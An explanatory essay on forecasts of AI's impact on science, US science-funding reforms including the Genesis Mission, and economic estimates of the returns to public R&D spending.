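There is some evidence that AI has begun to speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, recently estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from this that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Barring a deliberate slowdown, they now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning an AI that a company would rather keep than a team of the world's best human researchers.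 A few months earlier, the most bullish of them gave this only an even chance before 2029.

METR's estimate covers one company and has a wide range, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. AI research is also unusually easy for AI to speed up, because the work is mostly programming and the experiments run on computers. Doubling its pace does not imply a similar gain in a field where researchers must wait for mice to age, though it does give that field better models sooner.

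### How the forecasts have done

Nobody can yet check forecasts about biology in the 2030s, but some forecasts about AI can already be checked. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters, the people with the best records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. The table shows some of the results.

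| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
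| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, 2024) | OpenAI announced a solution in September 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | None by now (most forecasters) | None so far |

Some famous optimistic forecasts about AI have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five settled predictions, only one of which came true. The misses include Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. But five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample. AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress, is a better test because it contains many measurable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*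 (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75 percent.

Other experts still expect a much longer wait than Amodei does. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, reports forecasts of when AI will outperform top professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert forecast is 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the median superforecaster forecast is 2047.

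The same panel may already be too cautious about a nearer milestone, completing software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median expert expected AI to do this 80 percent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Todd thinks AI is on track to handle six-hour tasks by the end of 2026, up from three-hour tasks in April. At that pace it would reach eight hours in the spring of 2027. This is a reason to expect the 2050 date to move earlier too, though "every occupation" is a far higher bar than programming.

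*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey in which 91 percent of Anthropic's staff, but only 39 percent of American adults, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. According to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), the survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults, and the two groups had similar views of what AI can do now. Staff see new models early and use them heavily, so they may well know something the public does not, but they also have a financial and career interest in AI's success.

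The researchers put each group's answers into an economic model, which implied American GDP growth of 17.1 percent in 2030 for the median staff member and 5.4 percent for the median adult. The model may overestimate growth, since even the public's fairly modest expectations lead to growth that fast. Working scientists' expectations are somewhere in between. Of 528 scientists Anthropic interviewed, about 40 percent thought AI would carry out whole research projects on its own by 2030, and 16 percent thought it never would.

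### From benchmarks to discoveries

Amodei forecasts that powerful AI will come soon and that it will then make biology move about ten times as fast. The record so far supports the first forecast much more than the second. In the table above, AI beat every forecast about what it could do, but the forecasters who expected little effect on the economy were right. A Nobel-level discovery by 2030 would not settle the second forecast, because AI could make one great discovery without speeding up science as a whole.

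Benchmarks mostly consist of questions with known answers that a computer can mark in seconds. Todd expected a gap between answering such questions and having new insights, and gave AI only a 7 percent chance of solving a major open problem by the end of 2027. In mathematics, the gap turned out to be small. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of the most famous open questions, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important problems. This is the optimists' best evidence that high benchmark scores can lead to real discoveries.

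A mathematician can test an idea at a desk. *Does AI speed up research?* argues that in fields where checking is harder, original ideas are less likely to come from AI and remain the largest bottleneck. According to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report by Google, Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that researchers use AI heavily but that it helps less in the laboratory.

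Even in desk-based research, giving people a capable model does not immediately produce more finished work. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a randomised trial with social scientists who had not yet used coding agents (AI systems that write and run programs). The company gave 400 of them two months of free access to its agent, Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14 percent more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

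The trial probably understates what AI can do for someone who uses it heavily, because many people in the control group used AI too. For data analysis, 42 percent of those with free access used it, compared with 35 percent of the control group. Six months is also a short time in social science, so the extra projects may yet become papers, or researchers may never finish them, as happens with many studies.

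## The case for directing AI at chosen problems and reforming research funding

Social scientists who got free access to a coding agent started more projects but did not finish more papers. That result fits a third view, that the amount of money matters less than what scientists use AI for and what kind of research system they work in. Some of its supporters want companies to build AI for particular scientific problems rather than chatbots for everyone. Others, including the White House, expect AI to disappoint unless governments change how they fund science.

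### Science first, chatbots later

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, told The Guardian in August 2025 that if he had had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and researchers would have done more things like AlphaFold, perhaps curing cancer. He wanted this work to come before general AI, though he still thought general AI was important. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) reports that in the same interview he predicted change "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster."

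The low cost of AlphaFold is a good argument for his order. DeepMind reported in 2021 that it had trained AlphaFold 2 on 128 processor cores for about 11 days. At $1 an hour for each core, roughly what Google charged its cloud customers, that comes to about $34,000. The computing clusters that train frontier models cost billions of dollars, according to Kratsios. Other specialised systems have designed new proteins and helped control the plasma in fusion experiments.

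But the $34,000 covers only one successful training run, not the years of salaries, the failed designs or, above all, the data. Training was cheap partly because more than 60,000 experimentalists had already done the expensive work of building the Protein Data Bank. This reliance on existing data is also a reason to doubt that many more successes like AlphaFold will come easily. Kratsios says that problems suited to today's AI have a vast number of possible answers, plenty of well-organised data and a clear measure of success. Protein folding had all of these, including a regular competition that scored predictions against measured structures. There is no comparable archive for curing cancer, and success means that patients live longer, which takes years to find out.

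Defenders of chatbots reply that science benefits from them anyway. AlphaFold 2 relied on attention, a technique central to the transformer, which Google researchers had developed for translating languages, and it ran on chips that Google had designed for its own products. Hassabis has never worked only on science. In a conversation published as Hassabis and Manyika (2026), he cites AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and AlphaFold as examples of how he builds tools to test ideas. Since AlphaFold 2, chatbot customers have paid for far more chips and research than any science agency could have.

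General models now produce research results themselves, most clearly in mathematics, where AI has solved famous open problems. They also help with work that nobody would have built a special system for. Kratsios describes an effort to write a computer-checkable proof of the Prime Number Theorem, on how prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. More than 20 people worked on it for 18 months and got stuck. In September 2025, a startup using AI finished the proof in three weeks.

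This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks chatbots have been useless to science. It is a weaker reply to Hassabis, because it does not show that science gained more from chatbots than it would have from another decade of systems like AlphaFold. The people who can build such systems can also build chatbots, and most of the engineers who can train frontier models work at a handful of companies that pay more than any university can. Still, it is too late to keep chatbots in the laboratory, so funders now have to ask what private investors will leave undone. Those investors are much less likely to pay for another Protein Data Bank than for another chatbot.

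### A research system designed in 1945

The White House report *Science: A New Golden Age*, published in July 2026, extends that reasoning from AI to research as a whole. Kratsios wrote it as a successor to Vannevar Bush's report and begins with the linear model associated with Bush, in which knowledge flows one way from basic research to products. Kratsios objects that engineers constantly run into questions that basic science has not answered, and that industry often has the best equipment for answering them. Yet many federal programmes are still based on the assumption that basic research happens in universities and development in companies. The NSF is organised mainly by academic discipline, much as it was in the 1950s.

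Kratsios prefers a scheme by the political scientist Donald Stokes, who sorted research by whether it seeks fundamental understanding and whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr studied the atom to understand it, without a use in mind. Thomas Edison wanted a working light bulb and cared little about theory. Louis Pasteur wanted both understanding and use when he investigated why wine spoiled, so people call this kind of work "Pasteur's quadrant." Such work fits poorly in the linear model, which puts understanding at one end and use at the other. Kratsios counts the transistor and the computational study of protein folding as later examples of Pasteur's quadrant.

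Stokes's scheme describes modern science better than the linear model does, but criticism of the linear model is not new. Richard Nelson had come to a similar view of university research by 2006, and Kratsios says the model was a simplification even in Bush's time. The criticism also does little to settle who should pay for research. A winemaker would have paid Pasteur to save the wine, but much of the value of knowing about microbes went to people who never bought wine. Nelson's argument about spillovers therefore also applies to research done with a use in mind.

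Kratsios accepts this. In a budget memo attached to the report, he and Russell Vought, the White House budget director, tell agencies to seek a larger share for "foundational research", which includes both pure research and the Pasteur kind, relative to later-stage development. They say the government has an advantage over companies in research whose benefits are distant and widely shared, much as Bush did in 1945. They also want more money to go to the physical sciences and engineering, because much of the growth in non-defence research spending has gone to the life sciences.

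### Backing people and unpopular ideas

The bigger break with the past is how Kratsios would award the money. He describes a hypothetical young scientist who spends two to four months on a proposal, sends it to the NIH in February and is lucky to get an answer by the end of the year. If she gets the grant, she faces a lot of paperwork, because the government added at least 270 requirements for research grants between 1991 and January 2025. One study he cites found that lead scientists spend nearly half of their federally funded research time on such paperwork. AI could help her fill in the forms, but it would also help everyone else submit more proposals, which the same reviewers would have to read.

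Kratsios therefore wants to put individual scientists ahead of "legacy institutions." Agencies would give more long-term grants to people rather than projects, and more fellowships that students can take to any university. They would decide some small grants within days. They would also fund new kinds of organisation, such as the NSF's X-Labs, which are full-time teams that work outside universities and receive money as they reach technical milestones.

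His best-known proposal is the "golden ticket," which lets a reviewer fund a proposal without persuading the other reviewers. A private foundation in Denmark has tried it. Suppose five reviewers score two proposals on a ten-point scale, and there is money for one. The first gets 8, 8, 7, 7 and 7, an average of 7.4. The second gets 10, 10, 5, 4 and 4, an average of 6.6. An ordinary panel funds the first, although two reviewers think the second is outstanding. If either of them had a golden ticket, they could use it to fund the second.

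Golden tickets make sense if breakthroughs tend to divide experts, but bad ideas divide them too, and a reviewer could use a ticket to help a friend. The Danish foundation hides applicants' names and careers from reviewers to reduce that risk. The NSF has begun a pilot of the tickets. Kratsios suggests that the NIH choose at random which of its panels get tickets and then compare the results. That is sensible, because the case for golden tickets currently rests more on reasoning than on evidence.

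He thinks such reforms matter more as AI improves, because slow institutions, like missing data and slow physical processes, can hold back even a very capable model. Because AI research is already "flush with capital," he argues, the government's contribution is to direct AI at problems whose solutions would open up whole fields, "not funding AI in the abstract." Budget sizes support this argument, since an extra $1 billion would have covered less than a day of the four big technology companies' capital expenditure in 2025 but would add 11 percent to the NSF's budget.

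Choosing the problems is the difficult part. Research on lizard venom led to a diabetes drug, but nobody looking for one would have started there. Kratsios acknowledges this difficulty with the example of Bernhard Riemann's abstract geometry, which Albert Einstein later needed for general relativity. He wants agencies to fund a mix of targeted and open-ended research but does not say in what proportion.

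### The Genesis Mission

The Trump administration is trying to put this into practice through the Genesis Mission, which the president launched by executive order on November 24, 2025, to double American scientific productivity in ten years using AI. The administration compares it to the Manhattan Project, according to *The Genesis Mission*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Department of Energy leads the mission because its 17 national laboratories have many of the country's most powerful supercomputers, particle accelerators and X-ray sources. The laboratories employ about 40,000 people and receive about $20 billion a year.

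Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7 percent a year, but scientists have no agreed unit of output, so it is unclear how anyone would check this. In February 2026, the mission's director, Darío Gil, described a future in which research goes a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). The two figures may be compatible. If AI made half of the work in a project a hundred times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would take just over half as long, and productivity would roughly double.

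The plan centres on the American Science and Security Platform, a system that will link the laboratories' supercomputers, AI models, instruments and data. The laboratories will use one part of it, the American Science Cloud, to prepare their data for AI and share it with other researchers. They will work with companies in the Transformational AI Models Consortium to build scientific models from that data. AlphaFold came about in roughly this way, except that here the government is paying for the models as well as the data. The department announced $320 million for such projects in December 2025, most of it for national laboratories (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*).

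The mission also pays for automated laboratories. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory uses robots to make inorganic materials. In a closed-loop laboratory, a model proposes an experiment, robots carry it out, instruments measure the result, and the model uses the measurement to choose the next experiment. Kratsios writes that a new material can take around 20 years to get from the laboratory into use, and that such loops could cut this time by a factor of ten. That is probably too optimistic, because the 20 years include building factories and convincing customers, which automated experiments do not speed up. Scientists can also spend months getting instruments from different makers to exchange data, so Kratsios wants the national laboratories to use their buying power to demand open standards.

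In December 2025, the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. The president had asked in his order for at least 20 scientific challenges, and in February the department published 26, according to Zhang (2026). The order covers fields such as fusion, critical materials, biotechnology and semiconductors.

The largest sum came in July 2026, when federal agencies committed over $5 billion to the mission, according to *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026). *The Week of July 27, 2026* (AIP, 2026), a newsletter from the American Institute of Physics, lists some of the contributions.

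| Contributor | Sum | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | Over $250 million | For research awards |
| Members of the Genesis Mission Consortium | Over $800 million | May include services, such as Google's $40 million in AI use and cloud credits |
| Department of Defense | Over $200 million | Fiscal 2026 |
| Department of Defense | Over $1.3 billion | Fiscal 2027 |
| NASA | Over $100 million | Estimate for the next few years |

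The federal items in the table total about $1.85 billion, so most of the $5 billion must be elsewhere in the government's accounts. Much of the money in the table is for future years. A commitment may also be money that an agency already had and would have spent on other research, so the headline figure is a poor measure of how much science funding has grown.

The research awards are modest. The first 278 projects involved 142 universities, 157 companies and 16 of the 17 national laboratories. One award, for AI and nuclear energy, provides $60 million over three years, about a fifth of the total. That implies a total of about $300 million, which leaves the other 277 projects with less than $900,000 each on average. This looks more like an ordinary grant programme than the Manhattan Project. In October, the department added 18 awards and put the first-year total at 297 projects, according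 to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). These projects are only a few months old, so it is too early to judge the mission by its discoveries.

### Objections from scientists and Congress

*The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research*, from the British security think tank BISI, calls the mission's potential advances major but warns that it could widen the gap between institutions, because a few would control access to computing and the rules on data and intellectual property are unclear. The administration has responded by widening participation. Gil opened the mission's consortium to universities in July, and he wrote in the foreword to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission University/Science Philanthropy Summit* (2026) that success depends on the wider scientific community. Even so,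 giving so much of the early money to the national laboratories is hard to reconcile with a report that calls for favouring individuals over old institutions.

The wider reforms have drawn sharper reactions. UnHerd, an opinion magazine, called the strategy a "ruthless overhaul" that horrified many in the scientific establishment and thrilled others. M. Anthony Mills of AEI and Ari Schulman, the editor of The New Atlantis, discussed it in a dialogue, *‘It’s a form of apocalypticism applied to science policy’* (2026). Apocalypticism usually means the belief that an old order must collapse before a better one can begin. Schulman said he had spent a year struggling to make sense of the administration's agenda for science.

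Mills had raised a related worry in April 2025, in The New Atlantis' *The New NIH Director Has His Work Cut Out For Him*. That January, the administration had ordered agencies to stop reviewing new grants, which effectively froze over 80 percent of the NIH's $47 billion budget. Mills saw this as a challenge to the "basic social contract underlying federal science" rather than ordinary Republican cost-cutting. The phrase usually refers to the bargain in which the government pays and scientists largely govern themselves. An article in Commonweal likewise called the administration's actions "disruptive and indiscriminate" and said they had hardly changed the federal budget.

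Kratsios replies that elected officials should decide what public money is for, while scientists stay free to design and carry out the research. Few people would object to that division in principle, but it depends on whether scientists can trust the government to respect it. In the week after the report came out, AIP listed a story in the journal Science reporting that the NIH was again cancelling grants the administration disliked. AIP also noted that the NSF's graduate fellowships, which Kratsios wants to expand, had suffered in the past year's upheaval at the agency.

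Universities also object on financial grounds. They charge each grant for buildings, equipment and administration, at a rate that averages more than 40 percent of direct research costs at institutions with NIH funding. Kratsios notes that the same institutions often accept 10 to 15 percent from private funders, and concludes that much of the federal payment supports bureaucracy. Universities argue that foundations can pay so little only because the government covers most of the shared costs. For a project with $100,000 in direct costs, lowering the rate from 40 to 15 percent would save the government $25,000, but the university would have to find that money elsewhere or cut some of what it paid for. Kratsios agrees that part of the federal payment goes to legitimate infrastructure, but the rate alone does not show how much.

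Some supporters of reform think scientists have little choice but to accept it. *US Science Policy at a Crossroads* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, predicts that researchers who keep defending Bush's model will probably see further cuts, and advises them to align their work with national priorities, especially competition with China. This may be good advice for winning funding from politicians, but the research that helps a country compete is not always the research that produces the most knowledge.

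Members of Congress have focused on funding levels. On July 22, the day of the $5 billion announcement, lawmakers questioned Kratsios about cuts to research. He acknowledged that total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027, according to Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. The administration argues that money is not the main problem, because breakthroughs have slowed even though the government spends more on research than ever. But a falling total makes the administration's own goal of more foundational research harder to reach. For example, if federal R&D spending fell by 10 percent from its 2025 level, basic research would need to rise from 23.7 to 26.3 percent of the total to keep the same amount of funding.

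In an interview with Zhang (2026), *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil rejected reports that his office is diverting money from other research to Genesis. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that by November Gil had spent months asking Congress for more money. If Congress refuses, the mission can grow only by taking a larger share of budgets that also pay for the experiments and data its models need.

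## What public research spending has returned to the economy

Whether Congress should give Gil more money depends partly on the returns on earlier research spending. Economists have made several estimates of these returns for the United States, and most are very high. But the estimates cover all kinds of R&D, so they are weaker evidence about basic research than people often assume.

### Why the returns are hard to measure

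American productivity grew by about 2 percent a year between 1947 and 1969, and only half as fast over the next two decades. Public R&D also grew much more slowly after the 1960s. But companies' own R&D and public infrastructure had also grown unusually fast before the 1970s, so the timing alone does not establish which of these contributed to the productivity slowdown.

Research takes a long time to pay off, which makes the problem worse because much else changes in the economy in the meantime. *Public R&D Spillovers and Productivity Growth* (Dyèvre, 2023) cites a survey by Edwin Mansfield in which companies took an average of 6.4 years to turn a published academic finding into a product, and drug companies took 10.3 years. Those figures don't include the time between the grant and the finding.

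Spillovers also make the returns hard to measure, because many of the gains go to companies and countries that never received a grant. Studies of single agencies or grants can be good at establishing causes, but they miss benefits that turn up somewhere unexpected. Studying the whole economy catches more of those benefits but, as Clancy points out in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, leaves only about 70 years of data from one country.

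The economy also affects research budgets. Congress may raise research spending when the economy is strong, cut it to reduce a deficit, or raise it in a recession to create jobs. It may also favour fields that already look promising. If a new technology in one of those fields would have raised productivity without the funding, a simple comparison of spending and productivity overstates the funding's effect.

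### Tracing the effects of budget changes

Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Returns to Government R&D* (2023, last revised December 2025), have probably done the most to address these problems for the economy as a whole. They start from the money Congress votes rather than the money agencies spend, because companies and universities can often anticipate spending well in advance.

They collected R&D budgets from 1947 to 2019 for five agencies that account for about 90 percent of federal R&D: the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy, NASA, the NIH and the NSF. They then identified every rise of at least 5 percent and every cut of at least 2.5 percent after inflation. They found 257 of these large changes, about two-thirds of them increases.

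For each change in research budgets, they read budget documents, speeches, committee reports and newspapers to find out why Congress made it. They set aside 46 changes that were responses to the state of the economy, such as the extra money for the NIH in the 2009 stimulus package. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as catching up with the Soviet Union after it launched the Sputnik satellite, or reducing deaths from cancer. They found no case in which Congress raised research budgets because a boom had brought in more tax revenue. Including the 46 changes gives nearly the same results as leaving them out.

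That still leaves the possibility that Congress funds fields that are about to take off. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore compare productivity with what earlier data would have led one to expect. In simplified form, they estimate this equation separately for every quarter up to 15 years ahead:

productivity h quarters later = constant + b(h) × budget change + c(h) × earlier conditions

The earlier conditions include past productivity, past research budgets, and the share prices of technology, manufacturing and health companies, which tend to rise on news of a promising invention. A plot of the b(h) values shows how productivity typically moves after a budget change.

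The study measures budget changes by their effect on R&D capital, which is all past R&D spending minus an allowance for knowledge going out of date. When a change in non-defence budgets raises government R&D capital by 1 percent, productivity barely changes for several years. It then rises slowly, and after 15 years is about 0.2 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.

Other measures of research rise in a plausible order. The number of researchers rises three to eight years after the budget increase, and the number of new science and engineering PhDs peaks after about ten years. Valuable patents increase between years 7 and 13, starting before productivity rises. This order makes it more likely that the research itself caused the productivity gain.

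Some of the gain comes from infrastructure, though. After research budgets rise, state and local governments also build more schools, roads and water systems, perhaps because a growing economy needs them. Fieldhouse and Mertens subtract the effect of this construction, using other economists' estimates of how infrastructure affects productivity. The remaining gain is 0.11 percent for each additional 1 percent of R&D capital, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.15.

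### What a return of 171 percent means

Government R&D capital has averaged about 6 percent of GDP, or $6 in an economy with a GDP of $100. Adding 1 percent to that capital costs 6 cents and raises GDP by 0.11 percent, or 11 cents a year, a return of about 183 percent. Fieldhouse and Mertens also estimate the return directly, and their preferred figure from this method is 171 percent. Their reliable estimates range from about 140 to 210 percent, all for non-defence R&D.

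A return of 171 percent means that each additional dollar of R&D capital raises GDP by $1.71 a year for as long as that capital lasts. The government does not receive the $1.71, and the dollar does not grow by 171 percent every year like money in a miraculous savings account. R&D capital also wears out as newer work replaces it, at an assumed rate of 16 percent a year, so the return after depreciation is about 155 percent. A dollar spent once adds $1.71 to GDP in the first year, $1.44 in the second, $1.21 in the third and so on. With future gains discounted at 7 percent a year, the total is worth

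1.71 / (0.07 + 0.16) = $7.43

The Congressional Budget Office estimates the equivalent return on public infrastructure at 12.4 percent before depreciation. With a return of 171 percent, R&D would pay for itself in the long run, because the government would need to collect only 9 cents in tax on each extra dollar of GDP to pay to replace worn-out R&D capital. It has historically collected considerably more.

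The 16 percent is partly a convention, because nobody can observe how fast knowledge goes out of date. If knowledge never went out of date, an additional 1 percent of R&D capital would raise productivity by 0.18 percent instead of 0.11 percent. If it went out of date twice as fast as assumed, the gain would be 0.09 percent.

Fieldhouse and Mertens also estimate how much each kind of public investment contributed to past productivity growth. The table gives their middle estimates, in percentage points a year.

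| Period | Productivity growth | From non-defence government R&D | From public infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–69 | 1.98 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 1970–89 | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 1990–2009 | 1.15 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2010–21 | 0.87 | 0.19 | 0.09 |

Over the whole period, non-defence government R&D accounts for about a fifth of productivity growth. Slower growth in this R&D explains 0.23 points of the one-point slowdown in productivity growth after the 1960s, and infrastructure explains another 0.14. Nearly two-thirds of the slowdown must have had other causes. The table also doesn't explain the burst of productivity growth around 2000, which Fieldhouse and Mertens think had nothing to do with public investment.

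### Defence research

Fieldhouse and Mertens find no comparable gain from defence research. Productivity rises for a few years after an increase in defence R&D and then falls back. Depending on the method, the estimated effect on productivity of an additional 1 percent of R&D capital from defence ranges from −0.13 to 0.20 percent. None of these estimates is statistically distinguishable from zero, so they don't establish whether the long-run effect is positive.

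There are good reasons to expect a lower return from defence R&D. Military secrecy slows the spread of findings, and defence agencies spend most of their R&D money on developing weapons. Between 1956 and 2020, an average of 86 percent of federal defence R&D went to development and 3 percent to basic research. However, the benefits may take longer than 15 years to appear. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) studied defence R&D across several rich countries and found that it led companies to do more research of their own, with a small gain in productivity.

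Defence has accounted for more than half of US government R&D spending since 1947, so applying the 171 percent figure to "public research" in general is an overstatement.

### An estimate for the CHIPS and Science Act

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, best known for subsidising semiconductor factories, also authorised large funding increases for the NSF, the Department of Energy's Office of Science and the National Institute of Standards and Technology. An authorisation only permits Congress to provide money later, and Congress soon provided less than the Act authorised.

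Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, estimate what full funding would have done:

- Agencies would have spent about $33 billion more over ten years, in 2012 dollars.
- Government R&D capital would have been nearly 2 percent higher at its peak in 2028, a difference of about $22 billion.
- Multiplying that increase by the gain of 0.11 percent per 1 percent of capital gives 0.19 percent higher productivity in 2028, or about $41 billion of extra output that year.

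The extra output in 2028 alone would be larger than all ten years of spending. The gain would then shrink to about 0.05 percent by 2037, because the act raised budgets only temporarily and R&D capital wears out. A second method, which includes indirect effects such as building schools and roads, gives a gain of 0.2 to 0.4 percent after seven years or more.

The estimate assumes that the new money would have been as productive as past non-defence spending. That is uncertain, because NASA received the largest share of past increases, and the act would have given that share to other agencies. The estimate also assumes that laboratories could have hired enough good people to use several billion extra dollars a year.

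### Evidence from individual companies

The 74 years of data behind these estimates contain fewer than five non-overlapping 15-year periods in which to observe a 15-year effect. Fieldhouse and Mertens acknowledge that their confidence intervals may be too narrow for this reason. Other studies of the whole economy only partly address this problem. For example, *Directed Innovation Policies and the Supermultiplier* (Ciaffi, Deleidi and Mazzucato, 2026) uses different methods and also finds that public R&D has strong and lasting effects, but it relies on much the same period of American history.

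Dyèvre gets around this by looking at companies. With a co-author, he matched nearly 10,000 companies listed on North American stock exchanges to 3.1 million patents granted since 1950. He measured how exposed each company was to each government agency based on how similar their patents were. A company that sells equipment for growing vegetables indoors, for instance, is quite exposed to NASA, which developed ways to grow plants in space.

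In his main test, he looks at what happened to a company when the agencies it was most exposed to got more money. Much of the variation in budgets came from wars, the space race and oil shocks, which had little to do with how well a particular company was run. He allows five years for the money to lead to patents and another five for the patents to affect the company. He leaves out arms makers, aircraft manufacturers and drug companies, because government orders could raise their sales directly.

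In his June 2024 draft, a 1 percent increase in exposure to public R&D raises a company's productivity by about 0.025 percent over five years. If NASA makes up a quarter of a company's exposure and NASA's patents increase by 20 percent, the company's exposure rises by nearly 5 percent and its productivity by about 0.1 percent. That is a small gain for one company, but thousands of others get similar gains from the same patents. The companies also did more of their own research, although their sales and employment did not clearly grow.

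Dyèvre finds that spillovers from public R&D raise other companies' productivity two to three times as much as those from private R&D. His comparison relies on the patent office assigning applications to examiners more or less at random. Some examiners approve far more patents than others, so agencies and companies that happen to get lenient examiners end up with more patents for reasons unrelated to the quality of their research.

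This is some of the best evidence that public research is different in kind from corporate research. The patents are consistent with that, since publicly funded ones are more than twice as likely as private ones to draw on scientific papers, and they more often open up new fields. Smaller companies gain the most from publicly funded patents, perhaps because they can afford less research of their own.

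Dyèvre then uses his estimates in a model of the economy and attributes about a third of the slowdown in productivity growth between 1950 and 2017 to the decline in public R&D. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter of the slowdown after the 1960s to that decline. The similarity of the results is reassuring because the methods are so different, although both rely on many of the same political events. Dyèvre's figure is the weaker one because it depends on the model as well as the data. His sample also consists of large companies, and he measures research by patents, so he probably misses much of the value of unpatented basic research.

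### The space race

NASA's budget in the 1950s and 1960s strongly influences all these results. When Fieldhouse and Mertens leave out NASA, their central estimate stays at 0.11, but the confidence interval widens to between 0.08 and 0.20. Leaving out the years around 1960 makes the result only marginally significant. If the moon programme had done little for the economy, that would be a reason to doubt the high returns.

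Kantor and Whalley (2025), in *Moonshot*, looked for the benefits of NASA's spending in the places and industries that did the work. Their data cover American manufacturing from 1947 to 1992, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025). To separate the effect of NASA's money from how a place would have done without it, they looked for spending that came from the rivalry with the Soviet Union, partly using declassified CIA documents.

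They found that NASA contracts produced lasting gains in output, employment and investment in space-related industries. But they found no evidence of lasting productivity spillovers to other local businesses, and they call the overall economic effects "only modest." In an article from Florida State University (2026), Kantor says people have often treated the moonshot as an economic miracle, when its benefits were much more targeted.

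The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a comparison between places cannot detect a benefit that all of them share equally. Suppose NASA's research raised productivity by 1 percent across the country and by another 0.2 percent in the counties with contractors. Kantor and Whalley would detect only the 0.2 percent with their method, while a study of the national economy could detect both. Their method also leaves out research that NASA did itself or paid universities to do. Fieldhouse and Mertens find a national gain when they use only NASA's budget changes, though it appears more slowly than the gain from other agencies.

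Even so, Kantor and Whalley's result should lower confidence in the highest estimates. Their study compares counties within one country, which all had the same president, interest rates and oil prices, so it can rule out many explanations that a national study cannot. It is also good evidence against the popular argument that big technology projects create thriving local economies well beyond the industries they fund.

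### The return on all innovation spending

In *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (2022), Benjamin Jones and Lawrence Summers assume that long-run growth in GDP per person comes from innovation, and compare the value of that growth with the country's total spending on innovation. This means they don't have to trace the effects of individual budgets.

Imagine that the United States stopped all R&D for one year. It would save 2.7 percent of GDP, which is roughly what it normally spends, and lose that year's growth of 1.8 percent. The loss would be permanent, because GDP would be 1.8 percent lower in every later year than it could have been. At a discount rate of 5 percent, losing 1.8 percent of GDP every year for ever is equivalent to losing 36 percent of one year's GDP now. The benefit for each dollar of R&D is therefore

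0.018 / (0.05 × 0.027) = $13.30

The same numbers give a rate of return of 67 percent (0.018/0.027), the discount rate at which benefits would equal costs. Fieldhouse and Mertens use this figure when they compare the result with their own.

The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't require knowing who benefits from whom. If one company's invention helps ten others and ruins an eleventh, the growth rate already includes the net result. But the simple version overstates the return to R&D, which Jones and Summers try to correct. New ideas take time to spread, using them often requires buying new machines, and some growth comes from workers improving with practice. The table applies such corrections with round numbers chosen for illustration.

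| Assumption | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Simple version | $13.30 |
| Benefits begin ten years after the spending | $8.20 |
| R&D causes only half of growth | $6.70 |
| Using the new ideas also requires equipment worth 4 percent of GDP | $5.40 |
| Ten-year delay, with the equipment bought at the end of it | $4.30 |

Other corrections would raise the estimate. GDP leaves out most of the value of longer lives, and official statistics may understate how much products have improved. Foreigners also benefit from American research, although Americans benefit from foreign research too. Jones and Summers conclude that it is hard to get the average benefit below about $4 per dollar spent, and that including health and the other omissions could raise it above $20.

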